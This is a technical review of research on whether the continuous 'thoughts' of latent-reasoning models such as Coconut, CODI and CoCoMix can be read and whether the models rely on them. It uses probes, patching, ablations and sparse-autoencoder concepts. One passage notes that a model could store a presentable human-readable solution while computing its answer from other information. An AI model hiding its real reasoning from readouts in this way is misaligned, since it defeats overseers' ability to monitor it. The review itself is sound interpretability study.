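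Forward chaining suits arithmetic and not much else. Each step must be an exact function of its inputs, with a short list of possible operations to try. Each step must also depend on something in the question, because the method can alter a step only by changing the question. This excludes steps that draw only on the model's general knowledge. Logic problems are also a poor fit, because many steps would have the same result, such as "true", and the method couldn't distinguish them.

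### Swapping states between runs

Changing the question shows that the number decoded from a thought varies with the input as a formula predicts, but not that the model then uses that number. Activation patching tests this more directly by copying a hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues did this in December 2025 with CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, using three-step word problems. Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate result in the third thought and the second in the fifth, and patching confirmed that the model's answers depended on them. The medals problem follows the same pattern, with 17 in the third thought and 39 in the fifth. Forward chaining assumes that a given thought computes the same step when only the numbers in the question change.

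The layout differs between models. Goyal and colleagues had proposed that CODI on GPT-2 alternates between thoughts that collect numbers and thoughts that calculate with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in that model, but no clear alternation in CODI on Llama and none in Coconut.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave up word problems for a task in which every intermediate value is known and there is only one way to reach it. They trained CODI on a tiny transformer, with three layers, to process a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. The first state is *s*₁ = *x*₁, and each later one is

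*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1) mod 50

where "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the second state is 55 mod 50 = 5 and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. With three inputs, the only intermediate value is *s*₂.

Vocabulary projection found *s*₂ in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states, recovered it with near certainty. The last input, *x*₃, was readable only at the answer position. So the model computes *s*₂ during the thoughts and does the final step when it answers.

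Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong *x*₂ and patched in hidden states from a run with the right one. Patching restored the correct answer in every case at the start marker, in about 80% of cases at the first thought and in about 70% at the second. Patching after the second thought had no effect, although *s*₂ was still readable there. A probability of 0.7 in the projection therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the value at that point.

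Some of the later thoughts do hold usable information, however. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the markers or any of the thoughts, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts can evidently supply *s*₂ when the others are blocked, even though correcting one of them alone doesn't rescue a run in which the rest have the wrong value. The fifth and sixth failed both the attention test and the correction test.

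### Steps that the thoughts leave out

With four inputs, which require three steps, the thoughts of Liang and Pan's model contained both intermediate values. (Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise this study as finding intermediate states only below three steps, which is narrower than what the study's current version reports.) With four or more steps, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. This was still true with 31 steps, and giving the model anywhere from 1 to 20 thoughts didn't change the result.

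Liang and Pan's explanation is that much of the history makes no difference to the answer. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so it no longer matters which of them the state was. Any input that shares a factor with 50 merges states like this, and 29 of the numbers from 1 to 49 do. On a long list, one of the last few inputs has nearly always erased some of the earlier information, so a model can do fairly well by tracking only the end of the calculation.

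A prime number such as 41 shares no factor with any smaller number, so no states merge and every input matters. When Liang and Pan switched to prime numbers, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the thoughts. They found the same split in a second task without arithmetic, where they directly set how many of the operations merged states.

A gap in a decoded solution can therefore mean either that the projection missed a step, as it did with the 21 in the recycling problem, or that the model solved the problem without it. The decline that Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw on longer word problems could be partly due to the model skipping steps, though their problems are not designed to merge states in this way.

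### Readouts that learn to answer in words

A more ambitious approach than vocabulary projection is to train a language model to describe another model's hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts these states into a prompt in place of certain tokens, adds a natural-language question, and trains the oracle to answer it. The hidden states come from an ordinary language model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) developed oracles that read several layers at once and did preliminary work on estimating how certain an oracle's answers are.

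In *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal and undated post, a developer describes training such an oracle on the thoughts of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. The main difficulty was finding training examples, because no dataset pairs thoughts with correct descriptions. The developer used three substitute tasks: predicting how removing a thought would affect the answer, predicting the answer early, and guessing the question from the thoughts and the answer. The oracle's descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it would reply with the final answer, 72 in the example given. The developer blames the training tasks, which all involved the final answer and so taught the oracle to predict little else. This is a first attempt with a single model, but as with SONAR's decoder, fluent output is not evidence of accuracy.

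Turning a description of a continuous thought back into a vector would help check how much the description captured. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that learns to turn Claude's activations into text by rebuilding the activations from that text. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information. None of the studies above applied the method to Coconut or CODI, and a small rebuilding error would still not show which parts of the vector the model uses.

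Another option is to build readability into the latent reasoning model itself. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) adds a loss that requires the written solution to be recoverable from the thoughts. In one form, the model must decode the whole solution from all the thoughts, and in the other, each written step from a single thought. It decodes without the question as input, so it can't work out the solution from there, as it could in Hao and colleagues' early-stopping probe. But the loss rewards thoughts that contain a human solution, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. A model could satisfy the loss by storing a presentable solution alongside the information it uses to compute its answer.

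### Whether written solutions made the thoughts readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded only models that had learned from written solutions. Coconut's thoughts replaced written steps during training, and CODI writes out solutions with the same parameters that produce its thoughts. Both were also fine-tuned from models that had been trained only to predict words. This training probably made the thoughts resemble tokens to some extent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make the same point and warn that their encouraging results may be an artifact of it.

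Liang and Pan's ablations offer some support for that. When they removed the loss that pulls CODI's student towards its teacher, the last intermediate values stayed readable. When they also removed the training on written solutions, these values disappeared from the thoughts. The written solutions thus seem to matter more than the loss meant to pass them on to the student. But the model without either may simply have failed to learn the task, in which case there would have been no intermediate values to read.

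Designs with weaker ties to written steps are harder to judge, and the limited evidence comes from different architectures. Lu and colleagues, cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, applied vocabulary projection to a model that reasons by running the same layers repeatedly instead of adding thoughts to its input. They found little sign of structured, step-by-step reasoning, and the projections became less meaningful with more repetitions.

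## Whether continuous thoughts do the work they appear to show

When a continuous thought projects to a correct subtotal, the model must have computed or copied that number, but it may not use the thought to reach its answer. It could work out the answer while reading the question and then carry it through six thoughts that don't affect it. Projecting those thoughts onto the vocabulary would still produce sensible numbers.

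Researchers can test in three ways whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning its continuous thoughts appear to show. They can remove the thoughts and check whether the answer changes, alter them and check whether it changes to match, or train a similar model without the feedback loop and look for the same patterns.

### Removing the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker after anywhere from zero to five thoughts instead of the usual six, which forced the model to answer early. They compared each early answer with the answer the same model gave after all six thoughts, whether or not that answer was right. Their stricter measure is the stable match, the smallest number of thoughts after which the answer no longer changes. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the full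 reasoning:

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the two logic datasets, the models that reasoned in text needed about half or more of their steps, while the latent models needed almost none of their thoughts. On arithmetic, every model needed some of its steps or thoughts, but the number varied widely from problem to problem.

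Thoughts could still help without changing the answer, for example by making the model more confident in it. To check for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tracked the probability of the final answer as the thoughts accumulated. On the logic puzzles, it was close to 1 from the start. They also replaced each thought with the average thought for its position, which keeps what the thoughts have in common across problems but removes anything specific to one problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic it fell by 25 to 31.5 points for three of the four models and by 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama.

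Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a similar result with their own Coconut model, also built on GPT-2. It solved 96.6% of ProsQA problems when given only the question, and 99.0% with six thoughts. They suspect that the thoughts work as an "echo chamber" that strengthens an answer the model already has.

A model can answer ProntoQA questions without reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the category with the most onward links solves every problem in the dataset. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus leads to two further categories and lorpus to one, so vumpus is the right choice. The category with more links also appears more often in the question, so a model could choose correctly by counting words. ProsQA has more distracting paths, and a model that solves it without continuous thoughts may be searching in the layers that process the question. Dilgren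 and Wiegreffe leave that possibility open. If the search does happen there, reading the thoughts would not reveal it.

### What the training contributes

Coconut still beats GPT-2's written reasoning on ProsQA by about 20 points, but Hao and colleagues' own ablations suggested that the gain came from the training. They kept the staged schedule and trained one version with nothing in place of the deleted reasoning steps and another with identical pause tokens. These versions scored about 95% to 97%, compared with 97.0% for the full Coconut.

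The staged training schedule could teach the task by itself. Partway through, the model has to write "Every brimpus is a lempus" without first writing the two sentences that lead to it, so it has to work out those steps some other way. If it learns to do this from the question alone, it no longer needs the continuous thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the effect of training more directly, with a method they took from Cywiński and colleagues. They trained each model to answer in three modes: at once, after six thoughts, or after written steps. Markers after the question select the mode. All three modes therefore share the same parameters and the same training data, and any difference between them should come from what the model does when it answers. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers when the model answers at once, after thoughts, and after written steps:

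| Model | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 22.4 / 22.1 / 41.3 | 94.2 / 94.2 / 88.2 |
| Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 / 30.1 / 59.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 98.4 |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 27.8 / 33.7 / 37.2 | 79.8 / 80.0 / 72.6 |
| CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 / 33.7 / 53.6 | 96.8 / 96.4 / 94.8 |

On ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy when answering immediately is always within 0.4 points of its accuracy when answering after continuous thoughts. A GPT-2 trained only to answer immediately scored 76.0%, while the model also trained on written solutions and continuous thoughts scored 94.2% when answering immediately. Most of Coconut's apparent advantage over a model that doesn't reason seems to come from that extra training.

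The arithmetic column is harder to interpret. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it for latent reasoning alone and 22.1% when they trained it on all three modes. CODI on Llama fell from 56.0% to 33.7%. Training on all three modes evidently weakened latent reasoning, so a tie with answering immediately may not hold for a model trained only for latent reasoning. Cywiński and colleagues had found that thoughts added 4.9 points for CODI on Llama, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4. Both results are far from the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues reported when they compared separately trained models.

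### Altering the thoughts

Removing the thoughts also changes the shape of the model's input, which might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to what the thoughts contain. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping six thoughts in place and changing their content.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, applied this to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than the models in most Coconut studies. For each question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the model's thoughts with those it had produced for a different question. Accuracy barely changed (for Llama 3 8B, it went from 60.9% to 61.0%), and between 8% and 23% of answers changed across the four models. When they swapped written reasoning instead, 53% to 75% of answers changed and accuracy dropped sharply. In a separate experiment, they shifted the hidden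 states towards a chosen behaviour, which usually affected the output much more when applied to written steps than to thoughts.

They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders that encode little reasoning. But they trained these models to use thoughts on ProntoQA, a task that doesn't need them, and then tested the models on exam questions. Nothing in the training required the thoughts to encode information about such questions. The result is good evidence that latent reasoning learned on one easy task doesn't transfer, but it isn't evidence about arithmetic, where replacing the thoughts with averages removed a large part of most models' accuracy.

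Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut's training encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions whose correct answer was option C about 75% of the time, then tested it on balanced questions. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on ordinary data. For the open-ended questions in HotpotQA, they added passages to the training questions that pointed to the right answer. The model then scored close to 100% when the passage supported the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage supported a wrong one.

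These are serious failures, but they may have little to do with continuous thoughts. Any model trained on answers skewed this heavily could learn the skew, and the experiment did not include a model trained on the same data with written reasoning throughout. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors jumped after the first pass through the data, when continuous thoughts were introduced, but by then the model had also seen the hints for longer. They acknowledge that they did not deeply investigate why Coconut relies on shortcuts.

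A more precise way to alter thoughts is to transplant them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues ran a GPT-2 model on one problem (the clean run) and on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). They then repeated the corrupted run with hidden states from the clean run copied into chosen positions. To measure how far this restored the original output, they used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

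indirect effect = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

If the corrupted output diverges from the clean output by 4 and the transplant reduces that to 1, the effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the transplant increased the divergence.

On ProsQA, copying in the thoughts had almost no effect for any model, while copying in the states at the question's positions restored much of the original output. On arithmetic, copying in a single thought had a small effect, but copying in all of them worked better than copying any other group of positions, for both Coconut and CODI, even though the model was still given the wrong question. The thoughts must therefore contain enough information about the original problem to steer the answer back to it.

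Aswal and colleagues argue that the usual question of whether a model uses or bypasses its thoughts is too simple. A network often has several routes to the same answer, so a model that performs well without its thoughts may still use them when they are available. On ProsQA, both tests indicate that the model does not use its thoughts. On arithmetic, the thoughts influence the answer to varying degrees, and this influence is often concentrated in a few directions within the vector. They also report that thoughts with little influence hardly change from one step to the next. A readout such as vocabulary projection uses the whole thought, so the tokens it ranks highest may not reflect the few directions that matter.

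*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one hidden step at a time in Coconut and CODI. Aswal and colleagues report that the effects are uneven and can skip over neighbouring steps, and that the output leans towards an answer before the hidden states settle on one. Listing the thoughts in order, as if each led to the next, could therefore misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

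### Comparing with a model that lacks the loop

Aswal and colleagues also trained control models. One follows Coconut's staged schedule but receives learned pause tokens in place of its own hidden states, so no information passes from one step to the next through the input. Another is a Coconut model whose training draws problems from other stages with a probability of 0.3. They also ran the same readouts on a GPT-2 not trained on the task and on one trained to write out its reasoning.

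They first tested the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as search. After each thought, they had the model continue in words from "Every" and added up the probabilities of the categories that a breadth-first search would be considering at that point. After the second thought, standard Coconut put more probability on the correct category and spread it less widely, as Hao and colleagues had described. But the pause model did the same, so the feedback loop can't be what produces the pattern.

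The Coconut model with mixed stages reversed the expected pattern, putting a lot of probability on the candidates early and less later. This is awkward for the original analysis because Hao and colleagues probably used the same 0.3 mixing for their search tree. If so, the closest equivalent to their model is the only Coconut model that didn't show the expected pattern.

The arithmetic readings had the same problem. Aswal and colleagues projected each thought onto the vocabulary and counted how often the tokens included a correct intermediate value. The pause model matched more often than CODI, although it solved far fewer problems. CODI's alternation between collecting numbers and calculating also appeared in the GPT-2 trained on written solutions and in Coconut, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe had seen none. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the solution steps much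 less well further into the solution. The plain GPT-2 scored near zero throughout, so the projection doesn't find these numbers in every model.

It makes sense that pause tokens can hold subtotals, since each one gives the transformer another position at which to run all its layers. That position can draw on the question and earlier positions. A subtotal found there is still a real subtotal, so the control weakens the claim that the loop produces step-by-step reasoning more than it weakens the claim that the model computed the number.

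Aswal and colleagues' removal test shows how much each model depended on its thoughts. Each cell gives accuracy with the thoughts and then without them:

| Model (GPT-2) | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | 41.9 |

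On arithmetic, Coconut loses 28 points without its thoughts and the pause model loses 5, so the loop matters there. Unexpectedly, the mixed-stage model improves without thoughts, probably because its training kept including problems from the first stage, where the model writes out every step. Without thoughts, it probably goes back to writing out the steps, since its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model that reasons in writing. If so, removing the thoughts replaced them with written reasoning.

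### Whether one thought can hold several paths

In this debate, superposition means that a single hidden state represents several candidate next steps at once. This would give latent reasoning an advantage that written reasoning can't have, since a written step includes only one category.

There is a theory of how this could work. Zhu, Hao, Tian and colleagues (2025), whose paper Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, describe a Coconut model that searches a graph. Its thought after *i* steps is the average of the embeddings of all the points it can reach in *i* steps:

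thought *i* = (1 / *n*) × (sum of the embeddings of the *n* reachable points)

For Tom, who is a terpus and a dumpus, the first thought would lie halfway between the embeddings of those categories. If the embeddings have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of the thought with a category's embedding is about 1/*n* for each of the *n* reachable categories and about 0 for the rest. The model could in principle read the whole frontier of the search from one vector, and so could a person. In support of the theory, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on a modified ProsQA produced thoughts that matched reachable points more closely than unreachable ones.

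Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2, which had trained on ordinary text before it learned to use thoughts. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and compared the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer, and all other categories. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest until the end, when the final answer did. In Coconut, the final answer ranked highest throughout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same view from Hao and colleagues' averages, in which one category held most of the probability after the first thought. They report that this category is the model's final answer.

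That account doesn't fit the Alex example, where the leading category changed from "lempus" to "rorpus", since at most one of those can be the final answer. But the readouts differ. Hao and colleagues had the model continue in words, and a model that already has the answer can still write a sensible next step when prompted to.

The results changed when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. In the two-layer version, the correct next step led, but its neighbours kept a good share of the probability, as the theory predicts. They also varied the number of layers:

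| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The shallow models depend almost completely on their thoughts, while the deepest one doesn't use them at all. This may be because two layers are too few to follow a chain of rules in a single pass, so the model needs the extra passes that the thoughts provide. Twelve layers can follow more of the chain in one pass, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its thoughts useful. The training recipe may exaggerate the shallow models' dependence. It teaches a model to name the *i*-th category after *i* thoughts, so these models had little practice at giving the final answer without any.

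Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer a second explanation, that training on ordinary text teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. They averaged the embeddings of several random tokens, fed the result to Qwen2-1.5B and projected each layer onto the vocabulary. The probability distribution narrowed sharply in the final layers, however many tokens they had mixed. In a copy of the model with random parameters, it stayed wide. Random parameters are a weak comparison, since an untrained network would not be expected to favour any token.

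Their evidence supports depth more than earlier training as the explanation. A two-layer model that learned to write out its reasoning before it learned to use continuous thoughts still represented several candidates at once, so learning to predict tokens doesn't always destroy superposition. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, the same depth at which the models trained from scratch stopped using their thoughts, so depth alone might explain its behaviour.

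They also tried building superposition into the input directly, using a published method called Soft Thinking. Instead of picking one token, this method feeds back the average of the candidate embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32.5 billion parameters, the result was almost identical to the top token's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The weights were concentrated on one token, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about what a blend of 96% one token and 4% another would give. Many of the blends combined punctuation marks or prepositions, which are not evidence of alternative lines of reasoning.

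### How the training signal changes the result

Coconut and CODI leave their thoughts fairly free, because their training constrains only what comes after the thoughts or the state just before the answer. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compared them with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which constrain the thoughts more tightly. SIM-CoT, which they ran on top of CODI, trains a decoder to recover the matching written step from each thought. CoLaR averages the hidden representations of every few tokens of the written solution, five in these experiments, and trains its thoughts to match the averages.

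After the thoughts were complete, they added random noise about 100 times as long as a typical thought, which should have destroyed anything the thought contained. For the written reasoners, they added it to the last token before the answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the noise:

| Method | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
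| Coconut | 34.1 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 20.6 | 97.8 → 89.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | 43.6 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 27.5 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2 → 7.1 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 18.4 → 2.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 77.5 → 46.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | 43.6 → 0.1 | 61.7 → 0.0 | 81.0 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

The near-zero score in the last row means that the noise broke the model's ability to write an answer at all, since ProsQA offers two options and a model that guessed would get half the questions right. The score therefore doesn't prove that written reasoning matters more. The comparison among the latent methods is more useful.

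Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes a model less likely to bypass its thoughts. The arithmetic results on Llama fit this conclusion. Coconut and CODI kept about half their accuracy under noise, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR kept less than a fifth. On GPT-2, accuracy collapsed for all four models, and this order disappeared. On ProsQA, only CoLaR clearly depended on its thoughts, and SIM-CoT hardly did despite its stronger supervision. With no thoughts at all, CoLaR's accuracy on ProsQA fell to roughly the level of guessing, while the other three models barely changed.

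They then tested the search claim on arithmetic, where Coconut does use its thoughts. When they stopped the standard model early, it often gave the final answer instead of writing the remaining steps, apparently because the later training stages had overwritten what it learned in the earlier ones. They retrained it with problems from every earlier stage mixed in, which fixed this and raised GPT-2's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

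With the retrained model, they replaced the first few steps with thoughts and had it write the rest 100 times, with random choices. For comparison, a written reasoner wrote the same number of first steps without randomness and then continued at random 100 times. Each cell gives the result after thoughts and then after written steps:

| Steps before random writing begins | Different next steps | Different final answers | At least one of 100 is right | Most common answer is right |
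|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 28.4 / 9.3 | 82.3% / 62.2% | 44.2% / 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 21.8 / 4.2 | 75.7% / 48.3% | 40.0% / 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 15.8 / 1.4 | 69.1% / 44.1% | 39.4% / 43.6% |

Continuous thoughts leave more possibilities open than written steps do. Cui and colleagues interpret this variety as several reasoning paths held in one thought. They argue that a breadth-first search would accumulate more candidates at each step, but here the number rises slightly and then falls, so the model seems to prune its options as it goes.

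The same figures could also come from a thought that encodes the subtotal only vaguely. The model would then produce many different answers, and 100 attempts would include the right one more often by luck. The most common answer would be no more accurate, which matches the reported result. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check whether the different next steps are sensible for that problem or just nearby wrong numbers.

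Cui and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stronger supervision makes models use their thoughts but leaves less room for alternatives. In GPT-2, answers sampled after thoughts alone varied most for Coconut, with about 16 different answers per problem, and least for CoLaR, with about 3. On Llama, however, CoLaR's answers varied slightly more than those of CODI and SIM-CoT, so stronger supervision may not reduce variety beyond the smallest model. The loss of accuracy is clearer. CoLaR is the only one of the four whose ProsQA answers plainly depend on its thoughts, but it solves less than half as many arithmetic problems as CODI on both base models.

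## How CoCoMix mixes sparse-autoencoder concepts into hidden states

Researchers had to work out afterwards what Coconut's thoughts contained. Tack and colleagues instead trained CoCoMix to predict, at every token, entries from a dictionary of features that other researchers had already extracted from GPT-2. CoCoMix has no separate stage of reasoning in vectors. Anyone running it can look up its predictions at any point, but how much they learn depends on what the dictionary entries mean.

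### How a top-K sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features by rebuilding each hidden state from the few that it keeps active. The one behind CoCoMix works on the sixth of the 12 layers in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its encoder, *E*, turns the 768 numbers of a hidden state *h* into 32,768 numbers, one per feature. A top-K rule keeps the 32 largest and sets the others to zero, and the decoder, *D*, rebuilds the state from those 32:

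*c* = TopK(*E*(*h*))

*ĥ* = *D*(*c*)

training loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The decoder has one direction (a list of 768 numbers) for each feature, and the rebuilt state *ĥ* is a weighted sum of the 32 active directions. For example, with five features and K = 2, encoder outputs of 0.3, 4.1, −0.2, 2.0 and 0.9 would leave only the second and fourth features active, so *ĥ* = 4.1*d*₂ + 2.0*d*₄.

The method rests on the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, and that only a few are active at a time. If so, an SAE limited to 32 directions per state should do best by finding the network's own features. But the loss doesn't reward features for being recognisable to a person. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it and describing what the examples have in common.

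### Choosing which concepts to teach

The most active features describe the current text, and they may have little to do with the next word. Tack and colleagues therefore rank the features, or concepts, by an attribution score. They let GPT-2 continue from the rebuilt state, note the probability *p* that it gives to the true next token, and compute for each concept *i*:

score *i* = *E*(*h*)ᵢ × (gradient of −log *p* with respect to *c*ᵢ)

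The gradient estimates how much GPT-2's error would change if the concept were slightly stronger. Suppose one concept has an activation of 5 and a gradient of −0.1, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of −0.8. Removing the first would raise the error by about 0.5 and removing the second by about 0.8, so the second matters more even though it is one-fifth as strong. These estimates are linear and can be wrong for large changes.

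The four concepts with the highest scores become the training labels for that token. Both concepts in the example help GPT-2 but get negative scores, so choosing the highest scores under the published formula would pick the concepts that hurt the prediction. Tack and colleagues clearly mean the ones that help, and the sign is probably an error in the write-up.

Because the score depends on the true next token, the labels reflect the upcoming text more than the preceding text. The score also uses the encoder's output before the top-K rule, so a label can be a concept that the SAE set to zero.

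### Predicting, compressing and inserting

The new model reads the same text as GPT-2. Partway up its stack, at layer 4 of 8 in the smallest version and layer 6 of 24 in the two larger ones, a linear layer *M* turns its hidden state into 32,768 scores, *z* = *M h*. The concept loss averages the prediction error over the four labels:

concept loss = −¼ Σ log softmax(*z*)ᵢ, summed over the four labelled concepts

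The softmax makes the concept scores sum to one, so they only rank the concepts against one another. There is no threshold below which a concept counts as absent.

The model then keeps its 32 highest-scoring concepts and compresses them into one vector of the same length as its hidden states:

*ĉ* = *W* TopK(*z*) + *b*

The model inserts this continuous concept after the hidden state it came from, so the remaining layers process the sequence *h*₁, *ĉ*₁, *h*₂, *ĉ*₂ and so on. The full training loss adds the two objectives:

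total loss = Σ −log(probability of the next token, given the hidden states and continuous concepts so far) + 0.1 × concept loss

GPT-2 and the SAE only supply labels. Once training ends, CoCoMix predicts its concepts without them.

### What a person can read

At each token, a person can print a list of 32 concept indices with their scores. This list determines the inserted vector exactly, with no decoder in between, whereas a sentence decoded by SONAR does not exactly determine the vector it came from.

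The entries are hard to read because they are numbers, such as 23843, and each needs a label from elsewhere. Tack and colleagues print labels for six of the 32,768 concepts: website addresses, years and months, dollars, phones, politics and law, and an aggressive tone. A 1,000-token text would produce 32,000 entries to look up. Most of these would also have received little training, since at most four of the 32 entries at any token can match a training label. Tack and colleagues don't report how often the predictions match GPT-2's concepts.

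A concept's meaning may also drift, because the next-token loss affects the concept scores through the inserted vector and has ten times the weight of the concept loss. If raising the score of concept 23843 in contexts unrelated to website addresses improves next-token prediction, the next-token loss will reinforce it. In work on models built around named concepts, this problem is called concept leakage.

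### Steering as evidence

Tack and colleagues used steering to support their claim of readability. They multiplied a chosen concept's score by constants between −10 and 10 and examined the text the model then generated. As a check, they amplified the same concept in GPT-2's own SAE to see whether both models' outputs shifted in the same direction. The steered CoCoMix model has 386 million parameters according to the paper's text, but 350 million according to the figure captions.

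The website-address example is one of eight steered continuations printed for CoCoMix. The first four in the table follow the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", and the other four follow "Latent concept modeling is a".

| Prompt | Concept and label | What CoCoMix wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 23843, website address | A recommendation of Ticketmaster.com |
| Tickets | 15687, year or month | "by the end of the year", then broken text about fans and tickets |
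| Tickets | 12783, dollar | A free event whose ticket costs $25 |
| Tickets | 19193, phone | Praise for the iPhone as a way to buy tickets |
| Concept modelling | 15687, year or month | A way to help the community by the end of the year |
| Concept modelling | 19193, phone | A description of data in a relational database |
| Concept modelling | 6781, politics or law | White House policy |
| Concept modelling | 8984, aggressive tone | "thing? I'm not sure what is going on here." |

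Six of the eight outputs match their labels. The database text doesn't mention phones, though GPT-2 wrote about Android when Tack and colleagues raised the same concept in that model. The reply under "aggressive tone" sounds more puzzled than aggressive. Raising the year-or-month concept produced time expressions but no date. Tack and colleagues nevertheless describe the outputs for the second prompt as successfully aligned with the concepts.

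The examples show that some concept scores have the expected effect on the text, which nobody could check for a hidden state without a dictionary. But the examples are hand-picked, and the paper has no fluency score or comparison with randomly chosen concepts. Steering also pushes a concept far beyond its normal strength, and a concept that can change the text at ten times its usual score may do very little at normal strength.

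### Whether the model uses its concepts

The ablations are better evidence that the concepts help. Tack and colleagues ran most of them on the smallest model, with 69 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Training the model to predict concepts without inserting them improved its text prediction a little. Inserting a vector without training the predictions had little effect, and doing both worked best. Insertion alone adds parameters and positions but no information from GPT-2, so the improvement seems to come from the labels.

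The model that only predicted concepts improved even though no concept vector reached its later layers, so the concept loss must have changed its ordinary hidden states. A person who inspects the list of concepts therefore cannot see all of what CoCoMix gains from them.

In another ablation, the researchers trained the model to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected concepts, and performance dropped. They suggest that the SAE separates meaningful concepts from noise. Selection could also explain part of the drop, since the hidden-state version had no attribution score to pick out what mattered for the next word. CoCoMix needed noticeably more text when its labels were chosen by activation instead of attribution, a difference they put at 17.5% in sample efficiency. CoCoMix also beat a version that inserted a learned pause token at every position.

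The comparison with other forms of training puts the size of the gain in context. In knowledge distillation, the new model learns to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities, so it also learns from GPT-2 but without any concepts. The table gives average perplexity over three text collections (lower is better) and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, after 20 billion training tokens:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
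|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8 / 42.7% | 58.5 / 42.8% | 58.2 / 42.9% |
| 386 million | 24.2 / 46.8% | 23.4 / 47.0% | 21.4 / 47.5% |
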